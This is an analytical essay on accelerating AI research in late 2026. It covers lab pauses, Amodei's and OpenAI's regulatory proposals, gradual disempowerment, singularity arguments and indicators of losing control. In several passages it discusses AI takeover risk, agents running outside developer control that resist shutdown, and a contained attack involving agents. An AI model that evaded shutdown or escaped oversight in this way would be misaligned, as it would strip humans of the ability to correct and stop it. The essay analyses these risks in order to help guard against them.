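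On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The Associated Press described it in a headline as a promise to "self-police". Trump also vowed that day never to "stifle" AI. The American government had therefore endorsed some of the checks Amodei wanted but opposed the slower pace they were meant to support.

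Anthropic postponed the main training run for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He says no incident prompted it. Anthropic also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

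These decisions show that some developers can still stop, even while AI systems are doing a growing share of their research. Two of the leading companies paused at what OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls a "real competitive cost", which is evidence against the claim that nobody can slow AI research once AI starts to accelerate it. The pauses were limited, though. Anthropic continued its smaller experiments, and the Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол* notes that both companies kept releasing advanced models after September. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in the month when it should have started training their successor.

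Not every rival followed. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) had compared the mood in August to a yellow flag in motor racing, which requires all drivers to slow down and forbids overtaking, but added that AI companies had no formal agreement of this kind. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. It also reports that Logan Kilpatrick, a manager at Google, said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. OpenAI wrote at the end of November that it did not know whether other companies followed comparable standards.

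Outsiders mostly found out late. The public learned about GPT-6.1 Astra from a newspaper, and Amodei announced the postponed training run on the last day of the month in which it was due to begin. Late notice does little harm when a company has decided to stop, but if a company had secretly decided to go faster, a government that relied on such announcements would have had no chance to object.

### A speed limit for self-improvement

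Amodei's announcement was part of a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which asks for legislation. He rejects a complete stop because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first and doesn't want to give up its benefits. He also argues that voluntary promises are not enough. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), he thinks only a law can make companies in general comply.

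Under his proposal, companies would have to assess risks before training a new model, using it internally, or releasing it. Government agencies or approved auditors would test models, and officials could block training or release if a model was too dangerous for its safeguards. Most unusually, a model that was much more capable than earlier ones could not help improve its successors for 60 to 90 days, and a regulator could extend this period. The wait would give people time to study the model before it shaped the next one. Anthropic has begun testing a 14-day version on itself, with an exemption for safety and security research.

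The philosopher and mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) considers this far too little. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he compares it to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving lost in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He supposes, optimistically, that AI might need six more generations to reach dangerous levels once full recursive self-improvement begins. The table shows how much time different waiting periods could add under that assumption.

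| Wait for each generation | Most generations possible in a year | Total wait over six generations |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 26 | 12 weeks |
| 60 days | 6 | About a year |
| 90 days | 4 | About a year and a half |

The real delay would be shorter, because people and older models could continue the research during each wait. Even so, the law Amodei asks for might provide roughly the extra year or two that he considers so valuable, while Anthropic's own experiment would provide far less.

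A legally required wait would also rule out a finite-time singularity, because each cycle of Ord's loop would take at least 60 days. But it wouldn't limit how much each generation could improve, so four or five enormous jumps a year could still be too much for people to keep up with. A regulator would also have to limit the size of the jumps, for example by barring a company from continuing until its safeguards were adequate for its latest model.

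Critics disagree about whether the proposal is too weak or too strong. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports some of it, including Amodei's view that states should remain free to pass stricter laws and that companies should remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. But he thinks Anthropic's safety standards are badly inadequate, and that its race to stay among the leaders makes other companies race too. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei writes at length about controlling AI but never about controlling the officials who could switch it off. He expects large companies with many lawyers to write the rules and shut out new competitors. His suspicion is reasonable, because the head of one of those companies is drafting the principles, and it is a good reason to let courts and the public examine the regulator's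 decisions. But it leaves open how to slow a race without a regulator.

OpenAI published a rival plan within hours, proposing that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed people's abilities. The limits would rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, and the first would depend on whether people could still supervise the models. OpenAI suggests measuring capability by combining other tests with perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next word of a text. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that the plan doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it or what would happen if they didn't. OpenAI's chief scientist has admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between companies.

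These plans differ partly in who gets influence. OpenAI's would leave it with a few companies, while Amodei's would give elected governments a share. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, which may improve the chances of a law. At the start of December 2026, though, no American law required a company to wait before using a new model to build the next one.

### Losing influence slowly

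Even a perfectly enforced speed limit might not preserve people's influence. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose it even if AI's abilities never jump suddenly and no AI system tries to seize power.

They begin by asking why economies, cultures and governments serve people as well as they do. Votes and laws are part of the reason, but these institutions also need people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and cultures need people to create and pass on songs, stories and beliefs. Workers can strike and taxpayers can protest or leave, which gives companies and governments a reason to keep them reasonably content.

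AI then becomes a cheaper or better substitute for people in one role after another. A company that keeps its human staff loses business to one that doesn't, and a country that forbids the change falls behind its rivals. Companies and governments may therefore replace people with AI even if none of their leaders wants the overall result.

An institution that can manage without people has less reason to listen to them. A government that got most of its revenue from AI companies could ignore unhappy workers with little risk. Oil states are a partial precedent, because rulers funded by oil have often felt little need to bargain with taxpayers.

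Losing influence in one area also makes it harder for people to regain it in others. People with lower incomes have less money to spend on politics, and companies that have become richer can lobby for weaker rules. If AI systems also produce most news and entertainment, people may hear fewer objections. Eventually they might be unable to regain their influence.

This could all happen slowly. If AI took over 2% of the remaining paid work every year, no single year would look like a turning point, but after about 34 years people would be doing only half of the work they do now.

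The argument depends on AI eventually being able to replace people in nearly every role. Earlier machines also replaced most human labour. In 1800 most American workers farmed, and today fewer than one in fifty does. Americans have not become powerless, because they moved into jobs that machines couldn't do. If people stay much better than AI at some kinds of valuable work, they will keep some of their bargaining power, and the argument becomes much weaker.

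Pensioners also seem to count against the idea that people must be economically useful to have political influence. Most of them do no paid work, but politicians in rich democracies court them because they vote and own property. If people kept their votes and owned shares in the companies that ran AI systems, they might keep their influence too. Defenders of the idea can reply that pensioners live in countries that still depend on other people's work, and that laws protecting votes and property last only as long as somebody powerful supports them. No democracy has ever existed in which the state hardly needed its citizens, so we can't settle this disagreement by looking at history.

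Trustworthy AI advisers might warn people in time, but a warning doesn't remove the competition. A shopkeeper may learn from her adviser that replacing staff everywhere will be bad for everyone in the long run, but she will still have to match the prices of the shop next door. Good advisers could help shopkeepers, voters and governments agree on a common rule, and people would keep their influence if they agreed early enough.

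Nobody can yet say how likely gradual disempowerment is, because the case for it is almost entirely theoretical. But if it is possible, speed alone does not determine whether people lose control. They could lose their influence during 50 years of steady progress, or keep much of it through a very fast decade if they had prepared for it.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how much of the economy, culture and government depends on AI rather than people, taxing the revenue that AI generates, and making democratic institutions faster and more representative. Korinek and Stiglitz advise redistributing income once labour has lost most of its value, but by then workers would have the least power to demand it. It would be safer to give people shares in AI companies, or a legal right to part of the companies' revenue, while governments and employers still depend on human work. Slower progress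 would leave more time to do this but would not remove the need for it.

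## What would have to change for a singularity in the strict sense?

Most arguments for a singularity describe a faster route than gradual disempowerment, in which machines that can design better machines soon leave people behind. The philosopher David Chalmers set out a careful version in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). It has three steps:

1. People will build AI that is as intelligent as they are.
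2. This will lead to AI that is more intelligent than any person.
3. That will lead to AI as far beyond the cleverest person as the cleverest person is beyond a mouse.

Chalmers claims that each step will happen "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a disaster, a lack of interest or deliberate prevention. If governments banned the work and the ban held, AI would not become vastly more intelligent, but this wouldn't refute Chalmers, because he leaves open whether people could stop the process.

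The third step depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis. Harris's *Summary* (2024) of a later critique describes this as the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose each generation of AI can design a successor 10% more intelligent than itself. After 50 generations, AI would be about 117 times as intelligent as at the start, if intelligence can be measured this way. But if the gains halved every time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, AI would never become more than about 21% smarter than at the start.

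### Thorstad's objections

The critique that Harris summarises is *Against the singularity hypothesis* by the philosopher David Thorstad. He objects that Chalmers's evidence covers only particular moments. For example, Chalmers points out that Alan Turing was only somewhat better at design than the average person, but could design a computer when the average person could design hardly anything of importance. This suggests that a small difference in ability can sometimes have a large effect, but the argument works only if that happens in every generation. Thorstad also thinks Chalmers confuses intelligence with design ability, since some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but didn't design the first computer.

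Thorstad gives several reasons to expect the gains to shrink. Research productivity in the semiconductor industry fell about 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, so the industry had to spend far more on research to sustain Moore's law. Any component that is hard to improve could hold back the rest, and physics and money also limit progress. Better hardware also doesn't make machines proportionally more intelligent. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but computers' intelligence didn't increase nearly as much. In tasks such as chess, Go and weather prediction, exponential growth in hardware has brought only linear gains in performance.

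In an online reply to Harris's summary, Jaime Sevilla pointed out that standard economic models predict explosive growth even if ideas get much harder to find, as long as AI can do most useful work and the proceeds can pay for more AI workers. (The research equation behaves similarly when r is above 1.) Another reader thought the objection about slow components was too strong, since it would also have ruled out superhuman chess and Go programs. A third said that these components can partly replace one another; for example, a company short of data can use more computing power to generate it.

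Thorstad answered that he had listed diminishing returns as one reason for doubt, not as a decisive objection. He thought that anyone who predicted a singularity needed strong evidence to overcome such doubts. This was a fair demand in 2024. Since then, METR has estimated that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. This is much better evidence than the story about Turing, but it covers only one company over one year, and the argument holds only if the gains continue for many generations.

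### Greater intelligence is not loss of influence

If Chalmers is right and nothing defeats his argument, the result is a machine far more intelligent than any person. Whether people still have influence then depends on the machine's goals, what it can reach and what people have arranged beforehand, and his three steps don't cover any of these.

In the same online discussion, Harris distinguished AI that can do most economically useful work from AI that could overpower everyone, whatever they did to resist. Owen Cotton-Barratt suggested using "singularity" for something in between, an economy that grows more than tenfold in a decade. He considered this "compatible with humans remaining easily and robustly in control".

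Five changes would lead from the acceleration of late 2026 to a singularity in the strict sense:

- AI does all of AI research, including choosing the questions.
- The acceleration becomes self-sustaining.
- The acceleration spreads from software to experiments and production.
- People can't follow events even with AI's help.
- People can no longer redirect or stop the process, and can't regain the ability to do so.

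A singularity in the strict sense means the loss of both comprehension and influence, so those two changes are necessary and sufficient. The other three changes are steps on the fast route, and people could lose their influence without them, for example through gradual disempowerment.

### AI does all of AI research

The AI Futures Project has a threshold for this called the superhuman AI researcher. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) explains that a company reaches it roughly when it would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than have the world's best human team without AI. Such a company might still do better with both. AI would be doing *all* of the research, in the sense that matters here, only if removing people would not make the work slower or worse.

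Some recent results point that way. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems working alone have found better solutions to one AI safety problem than human experts had. In some situations, AI systems also predict better than experts which research ideas will succeed. One automated system came up with ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review for a workshop at a leading conference, though workshops can have lower standards than the main conference.

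There is also evidence that people are still needed. GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz notes that much of the debate is about "research taste", the ability to come up with good ideas and judge which are worth pursuing. He says people are needed for now because they are better at this than AI.

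People could go on choosing the research questions even if AI had better taste, but the delay this caused would matter more as everything else became faster. Suppose that choosing questions makes up 5% of the work and AI does the remaining 95% instantly. Research could then be at most 20 times as fast as before. This limit would hardly affect a company that had only doubled its pace, but a company approaching a 20-fold speed-up would spend most of its time waiting for its managers to choose questions.

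The change would have happened if a company let AI systems set its research agenda and divide its chips between projects without human approval, and its research did not get worse. An earlier sign would be AI systems that lead teams or make large purchases for the company. According to Anthropic's own figures, Claude led about a quarter of the company's research in late 2026, under human supervision.

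### The acceleration becomes self-sustaining

A company's research may keep accelerating only while it hires more people and buys more chips. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, in *The economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), therefore use a stricter standard, which Chan and colleagues quote. By this standard, acceleration is self-sustaining when AI systems alone can keep speeding up AI progress, even if outside inputs such as human labour and computing power for training stop growing.

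Suppose a company stopped hiring staff and buying chips on 1 January. Acceleration would be self-sustaining only if its models still kept improving faster and faster. A steady or falling rate of improvement wouldn't be enough, even if it was much higher than in the past. According to Chan and colleagues, a July analysis by Cunningham and colleagues indicates that AI had not yet made research productive enough for self-sustaining acceleration, but that newer systems were probably getting close. METR's finding doesn't settle the matter, because Anthropic's computing power was still growing.

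Unlike a software-driven intelligence explosion, a singularity in the strict sense doesn't require self-sustaining acceleration, because people could also fail to keep up with fast but steady progress.

Computing power for experiments is the most important uncertainty. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu fitted two models to data from leading AI companies. Extra research labour can largely make up for a shortage of computing power in the first model, but not in the second, which assumes that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest AI models. The data can't show which model is right, but Chan and colleagues conclude from this work that a software-driven intelligence explosion is impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion.

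Suppose a company has a fixed number of chips and its software becomes 100 times as efficient. If researchers can still learn what they need from experiments of today's size, the same chips can run 100 times as many. But suppose an experiment is informative only if it is at least a thousandth the size of the largest training run. Better software makes the largest run effectively 100 times bigger, so each experiment must be 100 times bigger too. The company can then run no more experiments than before, however many AI researchers it has.

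Chan and colleagues are unsure which case is closer to the truth. Small experiments may reveal little about the largest models, but researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small ones, and might get better at it.

Data could also run short, because the amount of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the current pace of progress after 2028. In mathematics and coding, models can learn from their own attempts because a program can quickly check whether an attempt worked. AI research has many such quick tests, while biology has far fewer.

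*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides the loop into three links: better models supply more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces better models. Given METR's finding, Davidson now thinks the first link is much stronger than he used to think, because two years' worth of progress at the old pace seems to have produced a surprising amount of extra labour.

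He has changed his mind only slightly about the second link, where computing power matters. The pace of progress at Anthropic doubled although training compute grew no faster than before, so extra labour can help even without faster growth in compute. But limited computing power could still stop the pace from rising beyond several times today's. Some algorithms may also work only in very large models, in which case a company with a fixed number of chips might never discover them.

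Davidson makes the good point that the speed-up makes a self-sustaining loop more likely even if AI didn't cause it. In that case, unless the company added people or computing power for experiments much faster, research must have become easier than expected, which would strengthen the third link. But he concludes that whether such a loop occurs "could still go either way".

A company could run a small version of the test by fixing one team's staff and chips for a year and measuring whether its rate of improvement kept rising. The result would be imperfect, because the team would also benefit from other teams' discoveries.

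### The acceleration spreads beyond software

An acceleration in software may not reach the physical world. *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* (Cotra, 2026) proposes testing whether it has by measuring how much progress fields such as batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft make in one calendar year. The progress is counted in years at the fields' average pace of discovery and improvement over the past 20 years or so.

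If battery prices had been falling by 10% a year, for example, a decade of progress at that rate packed into one year would cut them by 65%. One such drop could be due to luck or the end of a shortage, but similar jumps in many unrelated fields would be hard to explain without a general acceleration.

Cotra suspects that much of the disagreement about the dangers of AI is really about this number. Many people who aren't very worried expect human-level AI soon but think it will take a long time to transform the physical world.

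There was little sign of such a general acceleration in late 2026. AI systems helped design chips, but most of their striking successes were in mathematics, programming and parts of theoretical physics, where work doesn't have to wait for manufacturing. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time.

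As long as people run the power stations and chip factories, AI systems depend on their cooperation, which gives people influence. Factories that could maintain themselves and make more chips and robots without human workers would remove that source of influence. People could also lose their influence without such factories, for instance if AI systems acting only over the internet gained control by hacking or by manipulating the people in charge.

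### People can't follow events even with AI's help

AI gives people more to understand, but it can also help them understand it. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis was about 17.4 million lines long when he published it. Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #196* reports that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut it to 76,000 lines. Someone reading one line a second for eight hours a day would finish it in less than three days instead of about 20 months. The shorter proof may still be hard to understand, but the same family of models that made it so long helped make it far more manageable within days.

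AI explanations help people follow events only if people can tell whether the explanations are right. If the explanations were simple and convincing but wrong, people would believe they were following events when they weren't. A good test is to ask people who have studied an explanation to predict what would happen if one part of the system it describes changed, then change that part and compare the result with their predictions. Comprehension audits could include such questions.

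To find out whether the change had happened, auditors could pick results that affect important decisions and ask experts to explain them, with plenty of time and the best AI tools. If the experts succeeded, people would only have fallen behind and could catch up if progress slowed. If the experts kept failing, the ideas might be beyond human understanding, which is what Vinge expected. Falling behind could be just as bad in practice, because people might have to act on a result before they had time to understand it.

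In late 2026, people could explain some AI discoveries but not others. Most of the difficult ones were only weeks old, so it was too early to conclude that people could no longer understand what AI discovered.

### People can't stop it or regain the ability to

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix et al., 2025) grades loss of control by severity and persistence, from "deviation" through "bounded" to "strict". The Hugging Face attack was serious, but it lasted only days, and OpenAI then moved to contain the agents. A singularity would require something close to strict loss of control, because people would have to lose their influence permanently.

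Mowshowitz calls the corresponding moment the "Point of No Return", after which "human decisions can no longer change how things play out". He lists it separately from a visible AI takeover, which implies that people could pass it without noticing. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project wrote that humanity might no longer be in control within 3 to 12 months, and somebody asked, "what if we already lost control 3 months ago?" An OpenAI employee complained that some people use such phrases to mean extinction and others to mean something like gradual disempowerment.

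The pauses of 2026 show that the companies could still stop large parts of their work, at least when they wanted to. But Chan and colleagues fear that more capable agents might keep running on computers outside their developer's control and form networks that are hard to shut down.

Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency and now a member of the OpenAI Foundation's board, is more pessimistic. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, estimates that if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could, the chance of an AI takeover would be about 50%. He thinks developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security and risk management that would let them slow down later. The estimate is a personal judgment that nobody can check, but the advice doesn't depend on the exact figure and makes sense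 for anyone who thinks stopping may become harder.

Nobody could directly observe that people will *never* regain control, only that the systems kept running after a government or company ordered a shutdown, and that other methods of stopping them failed too. That observation would come too late to be of much use, so it would be better to hold drills. A company could choose a research job at random and time how long its staff take to stop every copy. If they took six hours, and a system could copy itself to another data centre in two hours, the company would learn before an emergency that its shutdown procedure was too slow.

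A shutdown drill can't show whether anyone would be willing to order a real shutdown. If every company had a working off switch but none would use it for fear of its rivals, the result might look much like a loss of control. A treaty or a law could still restore people's influence then, but it would do little if the systems no longer responded to the switch.

### Superintelligence within a year?

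The day after METR published its assessment, Cotra wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a "naive extrapolation" implies superintelligence within a year. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes her as expecting that the resulting systems could easily defeat human civilisation in a conflict.

Cotra reasons that better models speed up researchers, who then produce even better models sooner. Suppose, for simplicity, that a company already makes progress at twice its old pace, and that its pace doubles each time it completes what used to be a year's worth of progress. It would finish the first year's worth in six months, the second in three months, the third in six weeks, and all of the first ten in just under 12 months.

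The result depends almost entirely on how much progress it takes to double the pace. The table shows some alternatives, all starting from twice the old pace.

| Old years of progress needed to double the pace | Time until ten old years' worth of progress | Pace by then, compared with the old one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | More than 1,000× |
| 2 | 23 months | 32× |
| 4 | 39 months | 8× |
| The pace never rises again | 60 months | 2× |

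Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. It is also unclear whether ten years of progress at the old pace would be enough to reach superintelligence, or more than enough.

METR's main figure compares the average rate of progress after October 2025 with the average rate before, so it can't show whether progress is still accelerating. Progress could have doubled in speed once and stayed there, as in the last row. There is some evidence of continued acceleration. The Indian Express reports that METR found AI's contribution grew over time. The productivity gains reported by Anthropic's staff have also doubled within months, though self-reports are weak evidence.

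Even if the acceleration compounds at first, several things could stop it from continuing as extrapolated. One is training time. In the first row, the tenth year's worth of progress would take less than nine hours, while a large training run can now take three months. Companies could avoid some of that delay by improving a model after its main training, but nobody knows how far that can go. There could also be too little computing power for experiments, or the remaining ideas could become too hard to find. The gains on clearly specified tasks might not carry over to judgment about what to research. People could also decide to slow down.

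Lifland and colleagues come close to Cotra's forecast by several methods. They all think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. The dates for the superhuman researcher vary with the method:

- Their main model gives a median of February 2027 if they keep only the scenarios in which AI has sped up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026. It gives a later date if they also require the speed-up to have been only 1.2-fold in May.
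- Extending the recent trend in research taste in a straight line gives July or September 2027.
- Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does gives late 2027.
- Extending the productivity gains that staff report gives mid-2028.

The methods agree fairly well, but they aren't independent, since most of them rely on data from the same company. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up this large by November was under 4% in even the most aggressive version of Lifland and colleagues' model. They reasonably moved their forecasts in response, but such a large surprise is also a reason to distrust the model behind the new forecasts.

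Other people expect slower progress. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, though if there is no slowdown, he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. The data Naam collected on real research tasks also suggest slower progress.

OpenAI published its own data in mid-November. On a measure similar to METR's main one, it found only a small increase in its models' rate of progress, according to Mother Jones, although many of its employees were using AI resources worth tens of thousands of dollars a day. This is some of the best evidence against an imminent explosion, because if AI assistance reliably doubled the pace of research, it should have had a large effect at OpenAI too. Anthropic may use AI better or have been catching up, or pauses in training may have held OpenAI back. Any of these could explain the difference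 between the two companies, so it is risky to generalize from one company's year.

Mother Jones adds that recent gains came alongside huge increases in money and computing power, which may not continue. An end to those increases would matter a great deal unless the acceleration is self-sustaining.

Even if Cotra's forecast came true, that would show only that AI had become superintelligent. People would have had very little time to prepare, which would make them much more likely to lose influence, but whether they did would still depend on the systems' aims and on what people had done beforehand.

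### What people can and can't choose

Some of the five changes depend mainly on facts that nobody can alter, such as how quickly ideas get harder to find, how much researchers can learn about a large model from a small experiment, and how fast cells grow. If these facts are unfavourable, the acceleration won't sustain itself however hard companies try.

Favourable facts make self-sustaining acceleration possible, but somebody still has to supply the chips and let AI systems use them to build their successors. People also decide whether AI may set a company's research agenda, whether to approve automated factories, how much to spend on explaining results, and whether to keep a way to stop the systems. How much people comprehend depends partly on the limits of human minds, but they can choose to wait until they have understood as much as they can.

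Each change also makes others more likely. Rodriguez points out in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that if AI does more of the research, the next model arrives sooner and people have less time to check that it is safe before it starts work on its own successor. People who understand less also find it harder to see when they should intervene. If production becomes automatic, fewer people have jobs that give them the power to interrupt it.

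In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Cotra describes the dilemma this creates. Checking everything that AI systems do slows progress, but stopping without good reason to trust the systems gives them the power to take over. Better methods of oversight could ease the dilemma, but while it lasts, competition will push companies to check less.

These connections affect estimates of how likely the whole sequence is. As an illustration, if each of the five changes had a 50% chance and they were independent, the chance of all five would be about 3%. But if the first had a 50% chance and each of the others had an 80% chance once the previous ones had happened, it would be about 20%. The connections also give people a way to reduce the danger. For example, a required wait before a new model may help build its successor would slow the loop and give people more time to understand each model and to stop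 it.

### Indicators

People could make such choices in time only if they saw the changes coming. Many rules for AI focus on computing power, because chips are easy to count. Forethought warns that such rules would quickly become outdated in a software-driven explosion, when a company could build much more capable models with the same chips.

Chan and colleagues want companies to report on more than chips. Their proposals draw partly on *Measuring AI R&D automation* (2026), which Chan wrote with other colleagues. Besides AI's share of the research, the indicators include gains in algorithmic efficiency, where companies rely on AI for high-stakes research decisions, and how companies split their research spending between people, computing power for experiments and computing power for AI researchers. The table combines these indicators with Cotra's yardstick and the tests described above.

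| Change | What to measure | What would be a warning |
|---|---|---|
| AI does all of AI research | AI's share of research contributions, and who approves research plans | AI makes nearly all contributions and approves its own plans |
| The acceleration becomes self-sustaining | Gains in efficiency, compared with spending on people and computing power | Gains keep getting faster while the inputs stay the same |
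| It spreads beyond software | Old years of progress per calendar year in physical technology | Many unrelated fields speed up several-fold |
| People can't follow events | The share of important results that experts can explain with AI's help | The share keeps falling even when experts get more time |
| People can't stop the process | The time needed to stop AI systems in drills, and incidents in which systems evade controls | Drills fail, or systems keep running elsewhere after a shutdown |

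A company could make some of these numbers look better than they are, for example by counting a research plan as human-approved because somebody clicked a button, or by announcing its shutdown drills in advance. Outside auditors would help, but they would have to be independent. METR depends on AI companies for access, and one of the people who wrote its assessment of Anthropic received a job offer from the company during the project. That person declined, and METR now requires anyone in that position to withdraw from the work.
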